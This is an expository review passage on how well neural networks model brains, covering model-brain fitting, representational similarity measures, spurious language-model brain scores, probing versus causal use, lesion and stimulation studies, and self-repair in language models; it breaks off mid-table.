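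Each network turns a photograph into a list of activations. Avitan and Golan multiplied the list by a matrix **W**, fitted to the human choices, which can stretch the features and mix them together. The similarity *S* of two photographs is the sum of the products of their adjusted activations. Each of the three possible pairs gets a score *q*, which is *e* raised to the power *S*/*T*, where *T* is a constant. The probability that a photograph is the odd one out depends on the score of the other two:

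probability = *q* of the other two / sum of *q* over all three pairs

A higher *T* makes the choices more random. People don't always agree on the odd one out, and a person's choice matched the most common answer among the others 67.8% of the time. The researchers set *T* so that each network's simulated choices were equally variable.

They then used each fitted network to generate artificial judgments, refitted all 20 networks to those judgments from scratch, and checked which one best predicted judgments about new photographs. Guessing would identify the network that had produced the judgments 5% of the time. The analysis identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgments, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. It did little better at broader questions, such as whether a convolutional network or a transformer had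 produced the data (70.3%). More data of the same kind seems unlikely to fix this, because accuracy had levelled off.

Flexible fitting causes much of the problem by making different models more alike. Suppose network A represents size strongly and colour weakly, and network B does the opposite:

| Object | A (size, colour) | B (size, colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Big red | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Big blue | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
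| Small red | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

For A, the most similar pair is the two big objects, with a similarity of 3×3 − 1×1 = 8, so the small red object is the odd one out. For B, the most similar pair is the two red objects, so the odd one out is the big blue object. Suppose people choose by size. Fitting B to their choices can multiply its size values by 3 and divide its colour values by 3, which makes it an exact copy of A. A and B then pick the same odd one out every time, even though they disagreed before fitting.

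Real networks don't become identical, but the same effect appeared in the simulations. Networks tended to be harder to recover from their own data if their similarities changed more during fitting, or if they spread their information over more dimensions afterwards. The errors also favoured particular networks, and one version of a network called CLIP often fit best on data that others had produced. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Restricting the fitting made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted human choices less well.

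Avitan and Golan caution that their result concerns behaviour. Neural data contain many continuous measurements for each picture rather than one choice among three, so we can't infer from this study how often the same problem would arise with recordings. Their test was also easy in one respect, because the right answer was always among the candidates.

### Using differences between brains as the standard

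A mapping between a model and a brain can hide real differences if it is too flexible and predict poorly if it is too strict. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the flexibility by comparing animals with each other. Even two mice of the same kind don't have matching neurons, so predicting one mouse's activity from another's also requires some fitting. The inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that makes these predictions as accurately as possible. The researchers propose using the same functions to compare a model with a brain, in both directions, as though the model were another animal.

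They first estimated this class in a simulated population of AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression predicted one network's intermediate layers only moderately well from another's, which may partly explain why AlexNet predicted another AlexNet no better than it predicted a brain. The predictions were only moderate because of the networks' nonlinear function. The total inputs to the units were almost linearly related between networks, but the nonlinear function disturbed this relation, which then returned in the total inputs to the next layer.

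The networks used softplus, log(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU. Since softplus never reaches zero, a researcher can work back from a unit's activation to its total input. With a ReLU, inputs of −1 and −3 would both become 0. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the softplus, applied a linear map between the networks, and applied the softplus again. This predicted activity much better than ordinary regression.

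It also distinguished the layers better. To measure this, the researchers compared *a*, the average difference between a layer and the same layer in other networks, with *b*, its average difference from other layers:

specificity = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, specificity is 0.6. A strict method that matched individual units had low specificity because it failed to match the same layer across different networks. A very flexible method made different layers look too similar. An approximate version of the new method also gave the best predictions for recordings from 31 mice. In human fMRI, ridge regression predicted best, perhaps because fMRI averages over too many neurons for the nonlinear function to matter.

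It is useful to predict the model from the brain as well as the brain from the model. Suppose a brain area represents size and colour, and a model represents size, colour and something irrelevant. The model can predict the brain area's activity perfectly by giving the irrelevant feature a weight of zero, but the brain area's activity cannot predict that feature. In the human data, several networks predicted brain activity almost equally well, but they differed clearly in how well brain activity predicted them. The best-predicted network was one whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do in visual cortex.

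This work is good evidence that accurate prediction and correct identification can go together. But the specificity score measures whether a method can recognize the same layer or brain area in different individuals, which is easier than distinguishing two possible circuits within one area. Predicting the model from the brain can also underrate a model, since one of its features may look irrelevant only because nobody recorded the neurons that represent it. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that sampling few neurons could affect this comparison.

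In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) extend the original Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Their version also requires that a model's internal activity differ from brain activity no more than activity differs between brains. The researcher chooses a measure, computes it for every pair of animals and for the model paired with each animal, and tests whether the two sets of results differ. In a well-known macaque dataset and in mouse visual cortex, models reach about 90% of the consistency between animals. In an area of the macaque frontal cortex, the best models are far below that level.

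Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied this standard to 47 vision networks, using fMRI from ten people who watched three-second videos. In almost every visual region, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, partly because the other person's scan contains noise and a network's activations do not. The average activity of the nine other people is a substantially better predictor than one other person's activity.

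Höfling and colleagues then made the test harder in another way, by checking how well a model of one brain region predicts the others. One person's V1 predicts some regions of another person's brain better than others, in a pattern that is similar from person to person. A good model of V1 should reproduce this pattern. In particular, it should not predict high-level regions as well as it predicts V1, because V1 has not yet computed the complex features that those regions represent. Every network fell short of the brains on this test. Networks from the V-JEPA family, which had the highest overall scores, did especially badly in most regions. The researchers conclude that a network can predict a brain region well without being a good model of how that region works.

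Networks with similar scores can also predict different parts of the brain's activity. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used repeated scans of eight people to find patterns of activity in visual cortex that recurred reliably when a person saw the same picture. Three such patterns accounted for most of the reliable activity. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted brain activity about equally well overall but captured different patterns.

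### The same scores from differently organized networks

Nobody knows how the brain area works in any of these comparisons between networks and brains. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, returned to networks they could control. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an added incentive for units to specialize in particular digits. Both kinds reached about 98.5% accuracy.

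RSA and CKA measure whether two systems treat the same pictures as similar. Bertram and colleagues also represented each unit as a point, placed it near units that respond to the same pictures, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. Specialized units form separate clusters, while ordinary units form a continuous cloud.

| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
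|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

RSA and CKA showed no significant difference, although the units were organized very differently. The specialized networks also connected units for the same digit more strongly to one another, and did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits (28.2% correct against 31.8%). Bertram and colleagues' claim that the two kinds have "fundamentally different internal architectures" seems too strong, because the layers were the same and some measures of which units contributed to each answer changed only modestly. But the experiment shows that a researcher can change a network's internal organization without significantly changing these scores.

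In recordings from mouse retina and V1, they also found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons gave nearly the same scores as the whole population. We can therefore learn little from such scores about what the other 95% are doing.

### Language models and simple explanations

The debate is sharpest for language. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the language model GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset, and took this as evidence that the brain may also work by predicting the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found a much simpler explanation for most of the result.

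People in the experiment read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so if the second sentence of a passage was in the test set, the first and third were often in the training set. Since fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring scans are similar whatever the sentences mean. A model can therefore predict the second scan by recognizing which passage the sentence comes from.

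To measure how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about words, only about which passage a scan came from and how close together scans were within it. With the random split, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the GPT2-XL layers that had scored worst scored best.

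A sentence's length and its position in the passage also explained why untrained language models had scored surprisingly well. Some researchers had taken those scores as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. The two properties predicted the data better than the untrained model did, and adding the model did not improve the prediction. For the trained model, these properties and a fixed description of each word's meaning explained most of the score. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

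Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to many models and methods on three widely used datasets and reached similar conclusions. They note that many studies avoid these mistakes, and some favourable results survive stricter checks. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist with other measures of similarity and appear only for models trained on human language.

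*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compares the order of a model's layers with the order of events in the brain after each word. Models that predicted brain activity better also tended to follow its time course more closely (correlation 0.54). This is better evidence about mechanism than a single score because it concerns the sequence of steps. However, both measures rose with model size and with the amount of preceding text, so they could rise together without one explaining the other. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to behavioural evidence. Language models produce more text before answering the problems that take people longer, but a hard problem could slow both down for different reasons.

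*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) sets the strictest criteria so far, in the form of four tests. First, a model must predict brain activity better than both simple features and deliberately spoiled versions of itself, such as one whose activations are shifted in time so that they no longer match the words. Second, it must reproduce the relations between brain regions. Third, removing one kind of information from the model, such as sentence structure, must worsen the corresponding predictions more than others. Fourth, its scores must approach the consistency between brain recordings. Models beat the simple features in 196 of the 414 comparisons on the first test, but in all 196 a spoiled version or random features did at least as well. None of the 146 final combinations of model and data passed any of the four tests.

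Jia checked that the tests could give a positive result. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four tests, and in one dataset, recordings from one session passed the test of relations between regions when used as a model of another session. In a second dataset, one person's brain activity failed that test when used as a model of another person's, so a language model's failure on the same data means little. Most of the final combinations (134 of 146) came from a third dataset. Jia acknowledges that the controls may also remove some genuine signal about language. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result does not settle the question for the far larger models now in use.

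## Does finding information in recorded activity show that the system uses it?

If a language model predicts someone's brain activity, the model and the brain share some information, but the brain may not use it. Likewise, when researchers decode a property from recorded activity, the recorded system may not use that property.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in French, what 17 plus 25 is. A probe could almost certainly decode the language of the question from the chatbot's activations. Later parts of the network use that information, since the reply comes in French, but they may not use it to get 42. A probe might also decode the number of words in the question, even if the chatbot doesn't use that number for anything. So a property can be decodable without the system using it, and the system can use it downstream without using it for the behaviour in question.

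Accurate decoding does not establish either kind of use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*) used a linear probe to decode a property of the input with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The network's random weights had transformed the input while preserving information about the property, but the network had not learned to do anything with it.

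### A large weight on a channel with no signal

Researchers often look at a decoder's weights to find out where in the brain the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use two measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, to show why this can go wrong. Let *s* be the signal of interest and *d* a disturbance, such as the heartbeat:

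*x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*

Only channel 1 contains the signal, and the disturbance may be much larger. If the signal *s* = 1 and the disturbance *d* = 5, channel 1 reads 6. If *s* = 0 and *d* = 7, it reads 7, so a higher reading does not mean that the signal is present. Subtracting channel 2 recovers *s* in both cases, since 6 − 5 = 1 and 7 − 7 = 0. The best decoder is therefore *x*₁ − *x*₂, with weights of 1 and −1, which gives channel 2 as much weight as channel 1 even though channel 2 contains no signal.

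A decoder can even give the larger weight to a channel that is almost uncorrelated with the experimental condition. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise in channel 1. The best decoder is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which raises the correlation to 0.92.

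A decoder's weight shows how much a channel helps to isolate the signal, and a channel can help by cancelling noise even if it contains no signal itself. If several channels have nonzero weights, at least one of them contains the signal, but the weights don't show which. A channel that contains the signal can also have a small weight. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

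To find the channels that contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues calculate how each channel varies together with the decoder's output. For a single decoder with weights **w**, the result is

**a** ∝ **Σw**

where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the heartbeat example, the decoder's output is *s*. Channel 1 varies with *s* and the heartbeat does not, so **a** is proportional to (1, 0), which is correct. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. For instance, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers that work from the connections between brain regions. The weights of an encoding model don't need converting, because such a model predicts each channel from the signal in the first place. But even a correct map of the signal does not show whether the brain uses it.

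### Information that may go unused

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for decodable information that might also guide people's decisions. Fifteen people in an fMRI scanner saw 92 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. For each small cluster of voxels, the small volumes that fMRI measures, the researchers trained a linear classifier to draw a boundary between the activity patterns for animate and inanimate objects. If the brain uses the same information to decide, pictures whose patterns lie far from the boundary should be easy to categorize, and people should respond to them quickly. The researchers therefore compared the distances with the reaction times of 50 other people, who had categorized the same pictures online. A second experiment used 118 other pictures.

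| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first experiment | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second experiment | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The reaction times in the right-hand column are only for animate things and faces. For inanimate things and bodies, distance did not predict reaction time anywhere.

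These numbers are evidence that much of the decodable information plays no part in the decision, but they don't prove it. The brain might pool information over larger areas than the classifiers did, or use it for some other task. A correlation with reaction time doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either, since a large, colourful object might be easy both for people to categorize and for a classifier to separate. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude only that the information in the successful areas is in a format the brain could read.

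The useful format also depends on the task. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (Singer, Karapetian and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 60 photographs of scenes. The brain areas that predicted how fast people judged a scene to be natural or man-made were largely different from those that predicted how fast they recognized a particular kind of scene, such as a beach. When people had to report the colour of a small cross in front of the scene, the relationship reversed, and they responded more slowly to scenes with more distinct activity patterns. This suggests that information about the scene interfered with the task.

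With artificial networks, researchers can make sure that a property is useless for a task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still decoded tense from one of these networks with 82% accuracy, the same as when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the information came from the lists of numbers that represented individual words, which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When a similar network started with random lists instead, accuracy was only 60%.

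In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did better than guessing. Removing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe could also decode with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy fell, though six is a small number for judging a correlation.

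In that test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little for one version of the task and not for the other. A removal test also depends on removing the information thoroughly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deleted directions associated with a text's language from several newer models. The original probe often failed afterwards, but a newly trained one still decoded the language with more than 99.7% accuracy.

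A model can give a wrong answer even when its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with about 50 possible answers. A probe on the final layer found the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether a language model uses the direction that a probe finds. They studied how Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, completes sentences such as "[name] was born in 19". Using 8,000 names, they fitted probes to predict a person's birth year from the activations at the end of the name. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the other person's decade.

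| Probe | Error in decoding birth year | Distance from the other person's decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |

Both columns are mean squared errors. Without any swap the distance is also 13.7, so the direction that decoded best had no useful effect on the answer. The researchers' explanation uses principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The probe's weight on each component is

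*w* = *c* / (*v* + λ/*n*)

where *c* is the component's covariance with birth year, *v* its variance, *n* the number of names, and λ the penalty on large weights, which is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose the model uses a component with *v* = 4 and *c* = 1, and does not use another with *v* = 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the useful component a weight of 0.25 and the useless one a weight of 10. If λ/*n* is 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001.

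The ordinary probe's error of 0.07 makes it look more accurate than it is, because Emneby and colleagues fitted its 4,096 weights to 8,000 names and tested it on the same names. But the same gap appeared in a small network for which they could include every possible input of up to eight symbols, so chance patterns in a sample can't be the whole explanation. They also chose the ridge penalty that worked best in the swap test. A researcher who chooses the penalty only for accurate decoding may not find as good a direction.

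Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B, another small open model. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe and the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 12 features were on both lists. On new statements, removing features that ranked highly on both measures changed 12% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%, and removing random features changed 1%. The first group was likely to have the largest effect, since the researchers had chosen it partly for its effect on the answer. The 8.5% suggests that the features that ranked highly only for the probe also had some influence.

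Information that can be decoded from a system's activity is often also used by the system. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent the broader category that a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, directions found by a linear method worked fairly well both for decoding the category and for changing the words the model predicted. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked reasonably well, but changing the activations along the same directions had only a weak effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see the same problem in brains and artificial networks: decodable information may not be used. They recommend changing the information to see whether later computations change as expected.

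### Information that the system uses but the analysis misses

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook information that a system depends on. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one fixed digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained networks computed both perfectly for lists not used in training.

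The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property alone could predict. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that the easy property explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. Yet the network used both in the same way, since a single linear step turned the layer's activity into the two answers.

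A layer with two units shows how this misleads common analyses. Let *e* and *h* be the easy and hard properties, each +1 or −1 and independent of the other, and let the units' activations be 3*e* and *h*. The sign of each activation gives the value of one property exactly. But the first unit has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so the easy property explains 90% of the total variance and the hard one 10%.

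Principal component analysis puts the easy property first, and researchers often look only at the first few components. In the real networks, a plot of the first two components had two clusters, one for each value of the easy property. The hard property had little visible effect on the plot and appeared only in later components.

Regression has a similar problem. A model that computes only *e* can predict 90% of the variance in the two-unit layer. If the layer were a brain area, the model would get an excellent brain score despite missing half of what the area computes.

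Similarity analysis has the same problem. The two-unit layer has a CKA similarity of 0.99 with a network that computes only the easy property, with activation 3*e*, and 0.11 with one that computes only the hard property, with activation *h*. Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern for RSA in trained networks. Networks trained on several hard properties even resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy properties of the same inputs.

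That result is a problem for Feather and colleagues' proposal to use the consistency between brains as the standard for models. If brains are like these networks, a model could match a brain as well as another brain does without computing the hard properties. Nobody yet knows whether brains have the same bias.

Single units can be misleading too. Most units in the layer responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard property usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Labelling each unit by its strongest tuning would therefore miss much of the hard computation.

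The bias arises partly because networks learn easy properties first, and properties learned first tend to take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues taught a network the hard property before the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy property still took up more variance, so learning order is not the only cause.

The other cause is that a network can compute a hard property in more ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true by checking for "*X* or *Y*" and ruling out "both". It can also check separately for "*X* but not *Y*" and "*Y* but not *X*". The two methods produce different intermediate activity, and a large network can mix them, which spreads the computation over many directions. To allow for this, the researchers counted all the variance they could predict from any combination of the four inputs behind the hard property. The gap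 remained large when the network had learned both properties together but disappeared when it had learned the hard one first.

Similar biases appear in transformers and convolutional networks, although some combinations of task and training method reverse them. The easy property does dominate in one sense, because a larger difference in activity takes a larger disturbance to overcome. A researcher who finds only the easy property has still found something the network uses.

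Ignoring variance would not help, because most directions in the layer have no effect on the two answers. Emneby and colleagues' ordinary probe failed because it relied on such low-variance directions. A low-variance direction might contain a hard computation or nothing useful, and we can't tell which from its variance alone. Interventions can test a proposed direction, but researchers usually choose what to test using the same analyses that favour easy properties.

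### A computation on encrypted numbers

A linear probe could still find the hard property in these networks if the researcher knew to look for it. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Such a probe would fail there even if the researcher knew what to look for.

One such scheme, which Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and colleagues published in 2010, turns each bit *m* (a 0 or a 1) into a whole number:

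*c* = *m* + 2*r* + *pq*

The key *p* is a secret odd number, and *r* and *q* are new random numbers for each bit. Dividing *c* by *p* decrypts it, because the remainder is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. If the key is 101, a bit of 1 with *r* = 3 and *q* = 7 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. Another bit of 1, with *r* = 5 and *q* = 4, becomes 1 + 10 + 404 = 415.

A computer without the key can add the two numbers to get 1,129. Dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 18, which is even, as is the sum of the original bits, 1 + 1. The computer can also multiply the two numbers to get 296,310, which leaves a remainder of 77. That is odd, so the answer is 1, the product of the two bits. These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit. Adding four encrypted bits, for example, would compute Lampinen and colleagues' hard property. The remainder must stay below the key, so practical schemes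 use enormous numbers and have a way to stop the remainder from growing.

The encrypted numbers look like noise to anyone who records only them. Both 714 and 415 stand for 1, although one is even and the other odd, and the next 1 would be encrypted as a different number again. With a large enough key, an ordinary probe would do no better than chance at any step, and cryptographers believe that no practical analysis could recover the bits. The computation is still exact, so a researcher who has only activity patterns is not guaranteed to find everything a system computes.

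The example does not show that trained networks hide their computations this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. A network that encrypted its activity but gave readable answers would also need to decrypt its results, and a researcher who could read all its weights could look for the decryption step in them.

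## What do lesions and stimulation add, and how can they mislead?

Decoding alone can't establish whether a system uses a piece of information, so researchers also silence, remove or stimulate parts of the system.

Suppose a neuron fires whenever a monkey reaches for food. The neuron may drive the reach, the sight of the food may drive both, or the moving arm may send signals back to the neuron. A recording could look the same in all three cases. If a researcher stimulates the neuron at random times and the monkey reaches each time, neither the food nor feedback from the arm can explain the timing. Silencing the neuron then tests whether the monkey can reach without it.

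Even a clear effect doesn't show what the part does. Cutting a computer's power stops it from adding, but the power supply does not do the addition. Similarly, silencing face cells could impair face recognition whether the cells match the layout of a whole face, add up eye-like parts or use the surroundings. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation the part performs).

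### A song that breaks down and comes back

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song and repeat it in nearly the same form. Researchers believe a brain area called HVC generates the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of temporarily silencing Nif with those of permanently removing it.

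Researchers injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons into Nif in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as a young bird's babbling. In another experiment, they destroyed Nif in five birds with a toxin. When these birds first sang again, two days after surgery, their songs were much the same as before.

Someone who knew only the drug result would probably conclude that Nif helps compose the song, while someone who knew only the toxin result would conclude that adult birds can sing without Nif and might add that it has no effect on singing. To find out why the results differed, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. In four of 11 birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of the target. Activity in HVC immediately dropped sharply. The birds sang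 again after a little over an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC activity by the third. Earlier lesion studies had missed this temporary deficit because birds rarely sing in the first day or two after surgery.

The researchers' explanation is that HVC works like a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 5 to fire, and gets 3 from the previous link and 2 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 3, so the chain stops. If the neuron gradually becomes more excitable, until an input of 3 is enough, the chain works again. Nif's input was necessary at first, but it did not specify the song. Otchy and colleagues call such an area permissive. An instructive area, by contrast, supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks.

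A simulation of this chain predicted that, just after the lesion, songs would run slowly and often stop early, and the birds' songs did both. The pattern of activity in HVC also recovered mostly overnight, which makes practice an unlikely explanation. But nobody observed the neurons becoming more excitable, and the researchers could not exclude other mechanisms.

They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed it well when tested five to ten days later. One rat that had both treatments showed the same contrast. Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised, because the brain operates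 on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

Permanent lesions can mislead too. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that help control eye movements. Stimulating either area makes the eyes jump, but destroying either causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Someone who tested only single lesions might conclude that neither area matters.

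If a behaviour recovers, that also does not prove that its original mechanism has recovered. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. This disrupted the birds' song for 30 to 90 days. The song then returned, but some HVC activity stayed abnormal.

One remedy is to measure activity elsewhere in the circuit, as Otchy and colleagues did. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* recommends this because the indirect effects of silencing vary so much. For example, silencing the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse, so a change in behaviour might reflect the loss of almost any cortical function.

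### Language models that seem to repair themselves

In the finches, silencing Nif made it look more important than it was. In language models, removing a part often has the opposite effect.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and many components add to or subtract from it. Some of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much each head directly added to the score of the correct next word, then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 after the replacement, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair, and they found it in several families of model, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied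 greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the score rose after the replacement.

The finches' neurons changed over hours and days, but a language model's weights stay fixed when a researcher removes a head, so the compensation has to come from computations the model could already do. Rushing and Nanda identified two sources of this compensation.

The first is a rescaling step, in which the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head should leave 9.5, but if the rescaling raises everything by 2%, the score is 9.69 and the head appears to contribute only 0.31. By a rough estimate, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

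The other source is a later component that counteracts the head. If the head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a general form of this opposition is that explanation. They asked four open language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons strongly influenced the answer. Giving these neurons the activity they would have had for a matching statement with the opposite truth value cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57%.

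The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons by degrees. They used a dose λ, which is 1 for normal activity, −1 for the activity from the opposite statement, and 0 for the midpoint. They found that the contribution of many later components roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = *b* + γλ

Suppose *b* is 1 and γ is −1. The component contributes 1 − 1 = 0 when the signal is intact and 1 when the signal is removed. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to do nothing at first and then switch on in response to the damage.

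Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only after a loss. Self-repair may look so noisy because setting a neuron's activity to zero, or to its average, is a different dose for every statement. But these 81 components were tested on a single task, and the researchers had chosen components whose outputs were related to words such as "true" and "false".

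Removing one part of a circuit at a time can miss most of the circuit, because other parts can compensate for the loss (self-repair). GPT-2 small, an early language model, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The backup heads also look unimportant when tested this way, because the main heads are still working.

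To find the backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, first with the three main heads present and then without them. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are missing. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method requires researchers to already know which heads are the main ones.

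Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are active all along. Both descriptions fit a component that contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 after the loss. In the same name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight-line rule. But *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the word the model is about to predict, and finds that other backup heads work in a qualitatively different way. Heads with different causal roles may therefore follow the same rule.

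### Separating theories of how a mouse holds a plan

Silencing is most informative when competing theories predict different results. Janelia/HHMI's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes such a case, in experiments by Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues on mice that had to remember a planned movement. In the usual version of the task, a pole touches a mouse's whiskers in one of two positions. After a delay of a second or two, the mouse licks left or right to report the position. During the delay, the firing of neurons in a frontal area of both hemispheres predicts the direction of the lick.

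The researchers used a laser to silence these neurons briefly during the delay. Hu and colleagues list three ways the hemispheres might hold the plan, shown in the first three rows of this table. The fourth row adds the possibility that the plan comes from somewhere else.

| How the mouse holds the plan | Silence one hemisphere | Silence both hemispheres |
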